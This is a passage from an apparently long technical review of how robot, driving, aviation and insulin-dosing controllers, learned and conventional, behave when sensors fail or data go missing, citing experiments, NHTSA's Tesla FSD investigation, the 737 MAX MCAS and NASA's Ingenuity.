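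X-VLA was the exception, losing about 20 percentage points under the largest errors. It commands a target position for the gripper and needs the current position to choose that target, whereas the other policies mostly command a displacement from the current position.

Errors inside the controller were much more harmful than errors in the report to the policy. The controller is the conventional software that converts the policy's commands into joint movements, using its own estimate of the arm's pose. With 2-centimetre errors, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96.0% of episodes when only the report to the policy was wrong and 47.0% when the controller's estimate was wrong. With 1-centimetre errors, it succeeded in 97.2% and 89.0%. Cui and colleagues point out that their main test understates the effect of a real encoder fault, which would normally corrupt both the report and the controller's estimate.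 The controller experiment covered only one VLA and one task suite, with 100 episodes at each error size.

Some policies depend on proprioception even when their cameras work. In *ViewPACT*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that masking the robot's state sharply reduced the success of several policies on LIBERO, and that retraining them on images alone recovered much of the loss. The original policies had learned to rely on the state as a shortcut, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Accurate proprioception can thus be useless, helpful or essential, depending on what the policy learned to do with it.

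### Training with black images

The simplest remedy that Suh and colleagues tried was masked training. They replaced one camera's image with a black frame in 20 percent of the training samples, or in a third version replaced each camera's image in 10 percent. The table gives success rates in percent for π0.5 with proprioception in the Spatial suite:

| Images blacked out in training | Scene blackout | Scene freeze | Wrist blackout | Wrist freeze |
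|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Scene, 20 percent | 94.0 | 53.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Wrist, 20 percent | 16.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 30.0 |
| Either, 10 percent each | 85.7 | 12.7 | 68.3 | 8.7 |

With both cameras working, the success rate stayed between 93 and 95 percent. Training the policy to handle the loss of one camera did not help it handle the loss of the other, and may have made it more dependent on the camera that always worked.

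The results for frozen images suggest that policies learn to cope with blackouts in two ways. A policy trained with blackouts of only the scene camera can learn to rely less on that camera at all times, which also limits the damage from a frozen scene image. A policy trained with blackouts of either camera has to keep using both and may learn to switch when one goes black. A frozen image isn't black, so it would not trigger the switch. GR00T followed the same pattern, with 58 percent success under scene freeze after training on scene blackouts but only 7 percent after training on blackouts of either camera.

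To locate what the policy had learned, Suh and colleagues copied parts of the trained network into an ordinary π0.5. Copying the vision-and-language backbone raised success under scene blackout from 22.7 to 90.0 percent. Copying the image encoder raised it to 38.0 percent, and copying the part that produces actions raised it to 26.0 percent. The training therefore seems to change mainly how the network combines its inputs.

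Physical safety did not always improve when success did. After training on scene blackouts, π0.5 disturbed other objects in 6.0 percent of episodes under scene freeze, down from 25.3 percent in the first 105 steps. But for the version without proprioception, wrist-blackout training increased contact under a wrist freeze from 5.9 to 10.0 percent of the time, although it reduced excessive joint speed. The extra contact brought no benefit, since this version never completed a task under a wrist freeze.

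Flagging outdated images helped little. In a smaller experiment without proprioception, the researchers trained π0.5 with some old images and a flag showing which camera's image was old. When the wrist camera froze, the policy succeeded in 10 percent of episodes with the flag and 2 percent without it, a difference of four episodes in 50 that could be chance.

### Replacing a bad image with an average one

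The other main remedy requires no retraining. A VLA converts each image into a grid of *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent different parts of the picture. For π0.5, Suh and colleagues averaged the embeddings at each grid position over 2,550 normal training images. If an incoming image was completely black or identical to the previous one, the software replaced its embeddings with these averages. This resembles setting a missing reading to zero after standardisation.

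When the scene camera was frozen from the start, the replacement raised the success rate from 6 to 68 percent. When the wrist camera was frozen, the rate rose from 0 to 26 percent. Disturbance of other objects fell by about 16 percentage points in both cases.

Under scene blackout, the success rate rose from 22.7 to 64.7 percent, but the share of episodes with disturbed objects also rose, from 6.7 to 13.3 percent. Suh and colleagues suggest that black images suppress movement, whereas the policy may treat the average embeddings as a real view and act on them. An arm that moves more can finish more tasks but also knock over more objects. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what is within the arm's reach, which the success rate does not measure.

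The timing of the fault matters here too. When the wrist camera went black around the grasp, replacing the black image with an average one reduced success from 77 to 51 percent. An average wrist image probably does not show the object in the gripper, so it could cause errors in a policy that was working well with a black one. GR00T's success also fell with replacement under scene blackout.

The trigger would need more work on a real camera. A hand over the lens may leave faint noise in the image, so a check that every pixel is exactly zero could miss the blockage. Delayed images would also pass both checks.

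### Oil, plastic and water on the lens

Measured tests with a physically dirty lens are rare. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, smeared oil on a camera lens of a two-armed Astribot S1 robot and separately covered the lens with plastic. The robot had to pick and place objects, throw a small basketball, pour water and pack a doll in a box. The table gives the success rates of π0.5 in percent, with ten trials for each:

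| Task | Clean lens | Oil | Plastic cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Throw basketball | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Pour water | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Pack doll | 80 | 50 | 40 |

The losses of 10 to 40 percentage points are much smaller than those from a complete blackout of the wrist camera in the other experiments. This fits the way dirt on a lens usually reduces contrast without erasing the scene. When Fu and colleagues added digital noise to the images instead, π0.5 lost 60 to 63 points on the same tasks, so the noise was a poor substitute for real dirt.

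StableVLA, the testers' own model, filters its image features before passing them to the rest of the network. Its success rate fell less than π0.5's on most tasks, by 0 to 20 percentage points with oil and 10 to 20 with plastic. But its success rate with a clean lens was lower to begin with, and π0.5 still succeeded more often on average across the four tasks, at 62.5 percent against 50 percent with oil and 52.5 percent against 47.5 percent with plastic. Each 10-point difference on a task represents a single trial.

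Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, simulated water drops on the lens as blurred, semi-transparent circles, which do not bend light as real drops do. On the long tasks of the LIBERO-10 suite, the success rate fell from 90 to 68 percent for π0.5 and from 43 to 11 percent for SmolVLA, a much smaller model. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues point out that a spot on the lens stays in the same part of the image wherever the robot moves. Moving a wrist camera may reveal an object the spot was hiding, but the spot will then hide something else.

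Faults can also begin partway through a task. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) put a mesh over the overhead camera of a real SO-101 arm or switched off the room lights about 30 percent of the way through. On a scale where 1 means a completed task, SmolVLA's average progress was 0.51.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) plans a sequence of actions but carries out only the first part before planning again. One remedy for a camera fault takes the unused part of the last plan, which was made from a clean image, and adjusts the network until its new plan agrees with it. This raised average progress to 0.62, although no method made meaningful progress on a block-stacking task in the dark. If the image is bad from the start, there is no clean plan to use, and the adjustment made almost no difference in simulations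 of this case.

### Which results should apply to reinforcement learning

The exact success rates are the least likely to carry over. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *RobustVLA* that small random errors in the actions of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, reduced its success rate to 52 percent, and that errors twice as large made it fail completely. Reinforcement-learning studies often use errors at least that large. Guo and colleagues suggest a theoretical explanation. A policy trained on fixed demonstrations has little experience of recovering from its own mistakes, so its accumulated error can grow with the square of the task's length, while the growth is only linear with reinforcement learning in a live environment.

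A policy trained by reinforcement learning might therefore recover better from a short camera fault once the images return. The advantage should shrink during a long fault, because the policy still cannot locate the object.

With other training methods, a policy's commands should still look normal at first when a camera freezes, because this effect comes from the input. The limit on proprioception should carry over for the same reason. Which camera matters most and how much a policy uses proprioception are more likely to depend on the training data and the task.

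The gap between success and physical safety will probably remain, but the reward could change its size. Imitation learning cannot directly penalize collisions, whereas a reward can include a penalty for contact, as the Go2's does. Such a penalty teaches the policy to avoid contact only in situations that occur during training. If the cameras always work in training, nothing there rewards a safe response to a frozen image.

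*Merging and Disentangling Views in Visual Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) trained simulated arms by reinforcement learning with three cameras and measured their success with only one. Adding frozen images and the contact and force measures of Suh and colleagues to that setup would be a fairly simple way to test directly how much of the physical harm depends on imitation learning.

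## Sensor loss in driving and flight

A car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight keeps moving after a sensor fails, so its controller must keep choosing actions, whereas an operator can usually halt a robot arm that has lost a camera. There is very little public evidence about vehicles in service whose policies were trained by reinforcement learning. The best-documented cases involve a partly learned driving system and two conventional flight controllers.

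### Why doing nothing is also an action

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when its cameras fail, and the software responds by steering straight ahead. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, the car drifts about 3.6 metres sideways in two seconds, roughly the width of a lane. Holding the last steering angle works only until the bend ends. Braking to a stop at a moderate 4 metres per second squared takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres, and the car still needs steering over that distance.

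Slowing down is often a better response than stopping. If dust limits the view to 50 metres, a car that takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 67 km/h, but needs about 101 metres from 108 km/h. The car will slow down in time only if the software or driver notices that the view has shrunk.

A stopped car can also be a hazard. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by how responsibility is split between the human and the system. At level 2 a human supervises constantly, and at level 3 a human must take over on request. At level 4 the system must reach a *minimal risk condition* by itself, for instance by parking on the shoulder. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, a car that pauses in an active lane when a human driver would not is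 arguably only level 3.

An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air because its wings need forward speed to produce lift. A helicopter can hover, but only with constant corrections. When sensors fail in either aircraft, a pilot or backup controller has to take over during flight.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a level 2 system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone.

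By March 2026 the list had grown to nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and lists six more incidents for investigators to analyse.

The investigation concerns working cameras whose view is too poor. NHTSA limits it to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as dust in the air, and notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain. FSD relies on cameras alone to detect the road and other vehicles. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and then introduced a *degradation detection system*, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. It serves much the same purpose as an availability mask, except that the warning goes to a person.

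In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An image in which glare hides a car can look much like an image of an empty road. The same ambiguity arose for Rodrigues and Azevedo's traffic-light policy when a failed detector gave a queue length of zero.

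Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to NHTSA's closing summary of the first investigation (2026), Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In the other six, a car with the updated detector would probably have behaved the same way.

### What the regulator asked Tesla

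In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several concern the machine learning behind the detector. The agency asked for the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust, and the counts of correct and false alarms. It also asked for the threshold at which the detector triggers and any changes to that threshold.

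A lower threshold catches more degraded images but also raises more false alarms. On a clear road, false alarms annoy the driver and may cause needless braking. NHTSA therefore asks which updates since April 2023 reduced false braking in poor visibility and whether they made the system miss more real hazards.

NHTSA has also asked for the studies behind Tesla's 2024 change to the "FSD Degraded" alert, which turned it from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react at 30 metres per second covers 45 metres before touching the brake, so a warning one second before impact comes too late for the driver to brake, however clear it is. With an earlier warning, a silent yellow message could still delay the driver's reaction if the driver is not looking at the screen.

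In the letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras without radar. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone is poor evidence that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports that Teslas using FSD have 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. But Tesla states that the comparison does not control for weather or lighting. Drivers may switch FSD off in fog, which would lower its collision rate without making it any safer in fog.

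The nine crashes do not give a rate either. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. No one has published the number of miles FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The case appears to have still been open in early December, with no recall and no public reply from Tesla. Outside researchers have little information in the meantime. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) highlighted in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* how much redactions in federal crash records limit what the public can learn.

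Some recent crashes may have nothing to do with visibility. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in California and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). If the driver's account is right, he might have slept through even an early warning about the cameras.

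### How Tesla trains the driving network

FSD is the clearest case of a learned policy in this investigation, but how much of its training was reinforcement learning at the time of each crash is unknown. Tesla describes the core of the current system as a neural network that imitates good human driving. More recent versions also have a reinforcement-learning stage, which Tesla upgraded in version 14.3, according to the release notes in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026). The fuller notes in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update* mention difficult traffic-light examples from customers' cars and extra rewards for "proactive safety" around small animals.

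Version 15 followed in November 2026. Its driving actions come from a three-billion-parameter model, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026). The crashes that prompted the investigation happened with much earlier software, and NHTSA has asked Tesla which version was involved in each one. The crashes therefore cannot show whether reinforcement learning makes a car more or less likely to keep driving when its cameras are blinded.

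A reward for avoiding collisions could teach the network to slow down in fog, provided that the training includes fog and the vehicles hidden in it. If the training scenes are mostly clear, the same reward might favour confident driving, since slowing down in clear conditions reduces progress and prevents few collisions.

Research papers do little to fill this gap. Nüßlein and colleagues say sensor failures are especially severe in aerospace, nuclear energy, healthcare and autonomous vehicles, but they tested their method on eight standard benchmark tasks and a simulated robot arm.

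### Dirty cameras and robotaxis

In 2021, the American Automobile Association (AAA) measured how much a dirty or wet windscreen affects driver-assistance systems in production cars. Its engineers sprayed water over the part of the windscreen in front of the camera to imitate moderate to heavy rain. Cars with automatic emergency braking hit a stationary target car in 17 percent of runs at 25 mph and 33 percent at 35 mph. Lane-keeping systems let the car leave its lane in 69 percent of runs. When the engineers instead stamped the windscreen with a mixture of insects, dirt and water, they saw only minor differences in performance.

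How dirty a windscreen looks is a poor guide to the danger, because dirt often only dims an image, whereas moving water distorts it. The cars were ordinary models with driver-assistance functions, not vehicles driven by a reinforcement-learning policy, and a network that depends on finer image detail might respond differently.

Robotaxi companies try to prevent sensor loss with hardware. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, described a cleaning system in *A Fog Blog* (2021) that combines water-repellent films, bodywork that directs air past the sensors, pulses of air, and wipers. Waymo (2023) lists weather, road spray and organic matter among the things that soil sensors, and describes simulations of the airflow around the car. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a system that also has heating elements, which are meant to let a car continue in winter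 weather without pulling over.

When cleaning is not enough, the car relies on other types of sensor. Waymo's sixth-generation car has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars with overlapping views (Waymo, 2024). *Lidar* measures distance with laser pulses and radar with radio waves, which pass through fog much better than light does. Waymo (2026) describes lidar and radar as the backup when a camera's view is limited. They are only a partial backup, because radar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light.

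Waymo's new car can cover its surroundings with fewer than half as many cameras as the previous generation because each camera has a higher resolution. All else equal, one dirty lens hides a larger share of the view. But fewer lenses are easier to keep clean, and the lidars and radars still overlap with the cameras, so the net effect on safety isn't obvious. Waymo's accounts from 2025 and 2026 include no measurements of how the car drives with a camera covered and no explanation of how the company trained the software that chooses the car's movements.

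Zoox, another robotaxi company, positions its sensors so that their fields of view overlap. Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026) describes identical groups of sensors, called pods, at the four corners of the vehicle. Each pod sees 270 degrees, everything except the quarter that the vehicle blocks. Three pods can therefore see a distant object in any direction, but only the two pods on the left side can see a pedestrian close to the middle of that side.

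If mud covers one of those two pods, the other can still detect the pedestrian, but spray from a passing lorry across the whole left side may block both at once. Identical pods offer little protection against this kind of common-cause failure. A sensor of a different type, or a cleaning system, offers more.

### One false angle on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control function called MCAS acted on a false reading from one sensor. MCAS followed fixed rules rather than a learned policy.

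The sensor measures the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The sensor is a small vane that turns with the airflow, and the 737 MAX has one on each side of its nose. MCAS used only one of the two on any flight. It moved the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down when the reading was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

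On Lion Air flight 610, the left angle-of-attack vane read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their 2019 final report that someone had miscalibrated it during an earlier repair. If the true angle were 5 degrees, MCAS would receive a reading of 26 degrees and push the nose down. If that reduced the true angle to zero, the reading would still be 21 degrees, which could make MCAS push again.

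Pilots could counter each nose-down push from MCAS with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left angle-of-attack reading rose to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one was about 15.

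The mass on a line got stuck in the same kind of loop when its position reading froze, as did the robot arms' learned policies when their cameras froze. The vane on the Lion Air aircraft, however, still moved with the airflow, so a check for frozen readings would have missed the error. A comparison with the vane on the other side would have revealed it at once.

Boeing's revised software compares the two vanes and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up. MCAS also acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Switching MCAS off is acceptable because the crew can fly the aircraft without it. Engineers can use the same remedy for a policy that does all the flying only if another controller is ready to take over.

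### A lost frame on Ingenuity's sixth flight

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which also had a conventional flight controller, nearly had an accident on Mars on 22 May 2021 because of one missing image. Håvard Grip, its chief pilot, explained the event in an account for NASA a few days later.

An inertial unit measured the helicopter's acceleration and rotation 500 times a second, and the software added up these measurements to estimate position, speed and tilt. To stop errors from building up, the software corrected the estimate with the downward-facing camera, which took 30 pictures a second. For each picture, it used the time stamp to predict where ground features should appear, then treated any mismatch as an error in its estimate.

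About 54 seconds into the flight, one image was lost before it reached the software, and every later image had the wrong time stamp. If the stamps were off by one frame, or a thirtieth of a second, the ground would appear about 13 centimetres from where the software predicted at the planned speed of 4 metres per second. The software would correct an error that did not exist, then find another mismatch in the next image.

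Ingenuity began to swing back and forth, at times tilting more than 20 degrees, and its power use spiked. It still landed safely within about 5 metres of its target. Grip said this was mainly because the team had designed the controller with a wide margin of stability and the software to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent, so the false corrections stopped before touchdown.

By that point in the flight the camera had taken about 1,600 pictures, and the software had missed one. Every later picture was sharp and recent, but the software matched the pictures incorrectly with inertial readings. Under a fault model that counts only missing data, this fault would be rated almost harmless. A learned policy that combines a camera with faster sensors also depends on how their readings are matched. It is trained with a certain delay between the two, and a change in that delay can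 cause wrong actions even when each input looks normal.

### A collision-avoidance policy that expects to see again

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is closer to reinforcement learning than either of these controllers. Engineers compute its policy from a model of how aircraft move and a score for each outcome, rather than training it by trial and error. Kraske and colleagues point out that this calculation uses an approximate observation function, and that engineers must therefore check the policy against a range of realistic sensor models before deploying it.

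The calculation uses the *QMDP* method, which first finds the Q-value of each action as if the aircraft always knew the full state. In flight, it averages these values over the states that the other aircraft might be in and picks the action with the best average. This is fast, but it assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the next step.

An example with invented penalties shows why a long sensor outage could be a problem. The sensor loses track of an approaching aircraft, which is equally likely to be slightly to the left or right. Turning the correct way carries a penalty of 1 now, which doubles with each second of delay. Turning the wrong way carries a penalty of 100. A steep climb avoids the other aircraft in either case, but carries a penalty of 10 now and 5 more for each second of delay.

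| Seconds since the sensor failed | Turn left or right by guessing | Climb | Wait one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 51 | 15 | 4 |
| 2 | 52 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 54 | 25 | 16 |
| 4 | 58 | 30 | 32 |

QMDP assigns a low penalty to waiting because it assumes, every second, that the sensor will be back a second later and the correct turn will then be known. If the sensor stays dead, the aircraft waits four times and then climbs at a penalty of 30, when it could have climbed at once for a penalty of 10. A policy that accounted for how outages persist would climb immediately.

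The same weakness can arise in a policy trained by reinforcement learning if every outage in training lasts only a step or two. Waiting for the signal to return then works well, and the policy never learns when to stop waiting. The ACAS Xu example shows only how the basic calculation behaves, because a complete aircraft system can add separate rules for a lost track.

### What safety rules require

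Under European certification rules for large aeroplanes, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must not result from any single fault. It must also be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The limits are looser for less severe failures, so the number of sensors a function needs depends largely on how severe its failure would be.

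Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", well below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about three seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alarms that a faulty vane sets off. On the real flights, the crews faced several warnings at once. Boeing's reliance on one sensor followed from an optimistic assumption about how pilots would respond, and the same kind of assumption is at issue when FSD relies on a driver to take over after a late warning.

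Two international standards cover sensor loss in cars. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a camera that stops sending images. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a working camera that cannot see into the sun. Most of what NHTSA is investigating appears to belong to the second group. A system could meet every requirement in ISO 26262 and still fail to slow down in fog.

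United Nations Regulation 157, which many countries apply to automated lane keeping, requires the system to detect its own failures and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre* to stop the car, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request and with braking of at most 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately. A car at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres during those ten seconds, so the system needs enough working sensors to drive that far.

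Driver-assistance systems such as FSD fall under a different regulation, No. 171. Tesla has sought exemptions from parts of it, arguing that a network that imitates human driving does not fit rules written for deterministic software. In the United States, NHTSA is pursuing the FSD case under its general power to investigate safety defects, which lets it demand documents and fine companies that withhold them.

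Driverless vehicles need a different response to a blinded camera, because they have no driver to warn. Fox News reported in August 2026 that Waymo's cars have a second onboard computer that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one fails. Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes them as lacking a permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal and mirrors. On the day service began, NHTSA opened a review of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards.

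## Missing measurements in medical decisions

In medicine, a measurement is often missing because of the patient's condition, or because a doctor saw no need for it. Its absence is then evidence about the patient. Researchers call this *informative missingness*. A robot's camera, by contrast, usually fails for reasons unrelated to its task.

Doctors in intensive care order an erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a blood test, when they suspect inflammation or infection. Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues point out in *Missingness as Stability* (2019) that a record without this test suggests the doctor suspected neither. They cite an analysis of 272 common laboratory tests. For 86 percent of them, the presence of the test in a patient's record was associated with the odds of survival, whatever the result.

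Automated insulin systems are in everyday clinical use, but most run conventional control software. Researchers have tested learned insulin policies mainly on virtual patients. They have tested learned policies that advise hospitals mainly on *retrospective* data, the records of patients whom doctors had already treated, so those patients never received the policy's advice.

### Missing at random and not at random

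Statisticians classify missing data by what determines the gaps. *The Stationarity Bias* (Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Data are *missing completely at random* if the gaps are unrelated to any value, as when a wireless link drops out by chance. They are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on recorded values, and *missing not at random* if it depends on the unrecorded values.

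Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Suppose a ward has 100 patients, and lactate is 4 in the 50 sickest and 1 in the rest, so the average is 2.5. If the laboratory loses a random half of the samples, the remaining ones still average about 2.5.

Now suppose doctors test 45 of the sickest patients and 5 of the others, and the results average 3.7. If the sickest patients all have a fever and the record includes temperatures, an analyst can average the two groups separately and recover 2.5. The data are called missing at random, even though the doctors did not choose patients at random. If the doctors instead recognised the sickest patients by their grey skin, which nobody wrote down, the data are missing not at random. The results still average 3.7, but nothing in the record shows how to correct them.

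Vogt-Lowell and colleagues model sensor failures as independent of the robot's state. This assumption fits failures caused by a loose cable much better than it fits measurements missing from a hospital record.

### How a glucose monitor loses its signal

People with type 1 diabetes lack insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A *hybrid closed-loop system* connects a continuous glucose monitor to an insulin pump. Software adjusts the steady background (basal) dose, but the user requests a dose for each meal. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* describes the usual sensor, in which an enzyme under the skin generates a current proportional to the local glucose level. A transmitter sends the readings wirelessly.

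Glucose readings stop when a battery runs down, when the connection fails, or while a new sensor warms up, which often takes about two hours. *Presenting DiaData for Research on Type 1 Diabetes* (2025), which pools data from many studies, finds that most gaps last 10 to 30 minutes. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues used data from two clinical trials to build a fault model that separates single lost readings from longer interruptions, whose durations differ between day and night.

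Pressure on the sensor causes a different fault, called a *compression low*. When someone sleeps on it, the pressure displaces the fluid in which the sensor measures glucose. The reading drops sharply, then rebounds when the person moves. The software cuts insulin in response to the false reading, so the person's real glucose rises.

*Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* describes a child whose hybrid closed-loop system reduced or suspended insulin in response to falsely low glucose readings. High glucose often followed, and several times someone had to intervene by hand to restore control. The evidence comes from real use, but a single case cannot show how common the problem is.

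### Stale readings and approved devices

Suppose glucose is 200 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute when the signal stops. If the software repeats the last reading, a dosing policy keeps giving extra insulin for a glucose level of 200. The true level is 140 after half an hour and reaches 70, the bottom of the healthy range, after 65 minutes. The policy also can't detect the fall, because the repeated reading has a rate of change of zero. Insulin can act for up to about four hours, so the excess keeps lowering glucose after the signal returns.

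*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) reports that most commercial insulin systems use one of two conventional methods. A PID controller sets the dose from the current error, accumulated past error and the rate of change. Model predictive control uses a model of the body to forecast glucose and choose a dose. The CamAPS FX system, for example, uses an adaptive form of predictive control to adjust insulin every 8 to 12 minutes (*Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

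When readings stop, approved systems typically wait a short time and then return to a basal rate set in advance. After about 20 minutes without a reading, the Omnipod 5 enters a limited mode and delivers the lower of the user's preset rate and a rate the system has learned from recent insulin use. A preset rate cannot correct high or low glucose, but it does not respond to stale readings either. The fallback gives less protection against a compression low, because the sensor still sends readings that look valid.

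### Learned insulin dosing in simulation

Emerson, Guy and McConville trained policies for 30 virtual patients in the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers. The policies learned from a PID controller's recorded doses, without any trial and error. This approach, *offline reinforcement learning*, is standard in medicine because experimenting on patients could harm them. With complete readings, the best policy kept glucose in the healthy range 65.3 percent of the time, compared with 61.6 percent for the PID controller.

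The team then interrupted the readings once or twice a day for up to 30 minutes, removing at most about 4 percent of them. The software replaced each missing reading with the target of 144 mg/dL, so that the PID controller would not give a large dose without accurate data. Time in range fell by 7.32 percentage points. Emerson and colleagues suggest that the policy could not distinguish the substitute from a real reading of 144 mg/dL.

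The PID controller probably lost nearly as much, since the learned policy still led by at least 2.83 points. A substitute value can also disrupt conventional control. If glucose is 220 mg/dL when the signal stops, the reading appears to fall by 76 mg/dL in one three-minute step, and the controller's rate-of-change term cuts insulin. When the signal returns, the reading falsely appears to rise.

Carrying the last value forward also causes systematic errors. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues hid an hour of simulated readings around each episode of low glucose. The true average was 83 mg/dL, and the last value was on average 23 mg/dL too high, which would encourage too much insulin. In gaps of about four hours around a meal peak, it was 44 mg/dL too low. During stable periods, drawing a straight line across the gap was more accurate than the neural networks they tested. Because glucose is stable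 most of the time, a test with randomly placed gaps can make simple filling look safer than it is.

Chasalow, Wu and Murphy (2025) point out in *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* that a policy learning online must fill in each missing value and act immediately, so later data depend on earlier guesses. An availability mask, which records which values were measured, would at least mark the guesses. *GlucoFM* (2026), a model that learns patterns in glucose data but does not choose doses, keeps such a mask throughout training.

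Xiang, Kong and colleagues addressed the dosing problem in *Partially observable reinforcement learning for blood glucose control under missing data* (2026). *Admissable* groups their method with others that fill in missing data before training the policy.

### Teaching a policy to ignore false lows

*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use human feedback to reduce the response to compression lows. Patients would mark good and bad dosing decisions in their past data, and a reward model would learn from the marks. The experiment replaced the patients with a formula that rewarded higher doses whenever glucose changed by more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes, a typical sign of a compression low.

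On three virtual patients, the policy still wrongly reduced insulin after a compression low, but by less. The average dose after the low rose from 0.024 to 0.032 units a minute, and glucose variability over the next eight hours fell from 32.7 to 31.1 percent.

The rule could be dangerous if glucose really fell that fast, because it would reward more insulin just when the patient needed less. Tests of the method therefore need to include real rapid falls as well as false ones. Emerson and colleagues describe reinforcement-learning glucose controllers as still unsuitable for real-world use, partly because they lack functions that simpler systems have.

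Sensor faults can also coincide with pump faults. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* names pressure on the sensor and failed insulin delivery as two major faults in these systems. If a pump's tubing leaks, glucose rises, and a sensor that drifts downwards can hide the rise. *DiabAgent* (2026) tested an automated agent on virtual patients. Glucose control was weaker in some cases, including an adolescent with both a leak and programmed sensor drift.

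### When no test suggests a stable patient

Hospital data rarely arrive at the regular intervals that standard reinforcement learning requires. Researchers therefore often divide each stay into equal periods, commonly four hours, and fill empty periods with the most recent value. A test that a hospital runs once a day is then missing from five periods in six, even if nothing has gone wrong.

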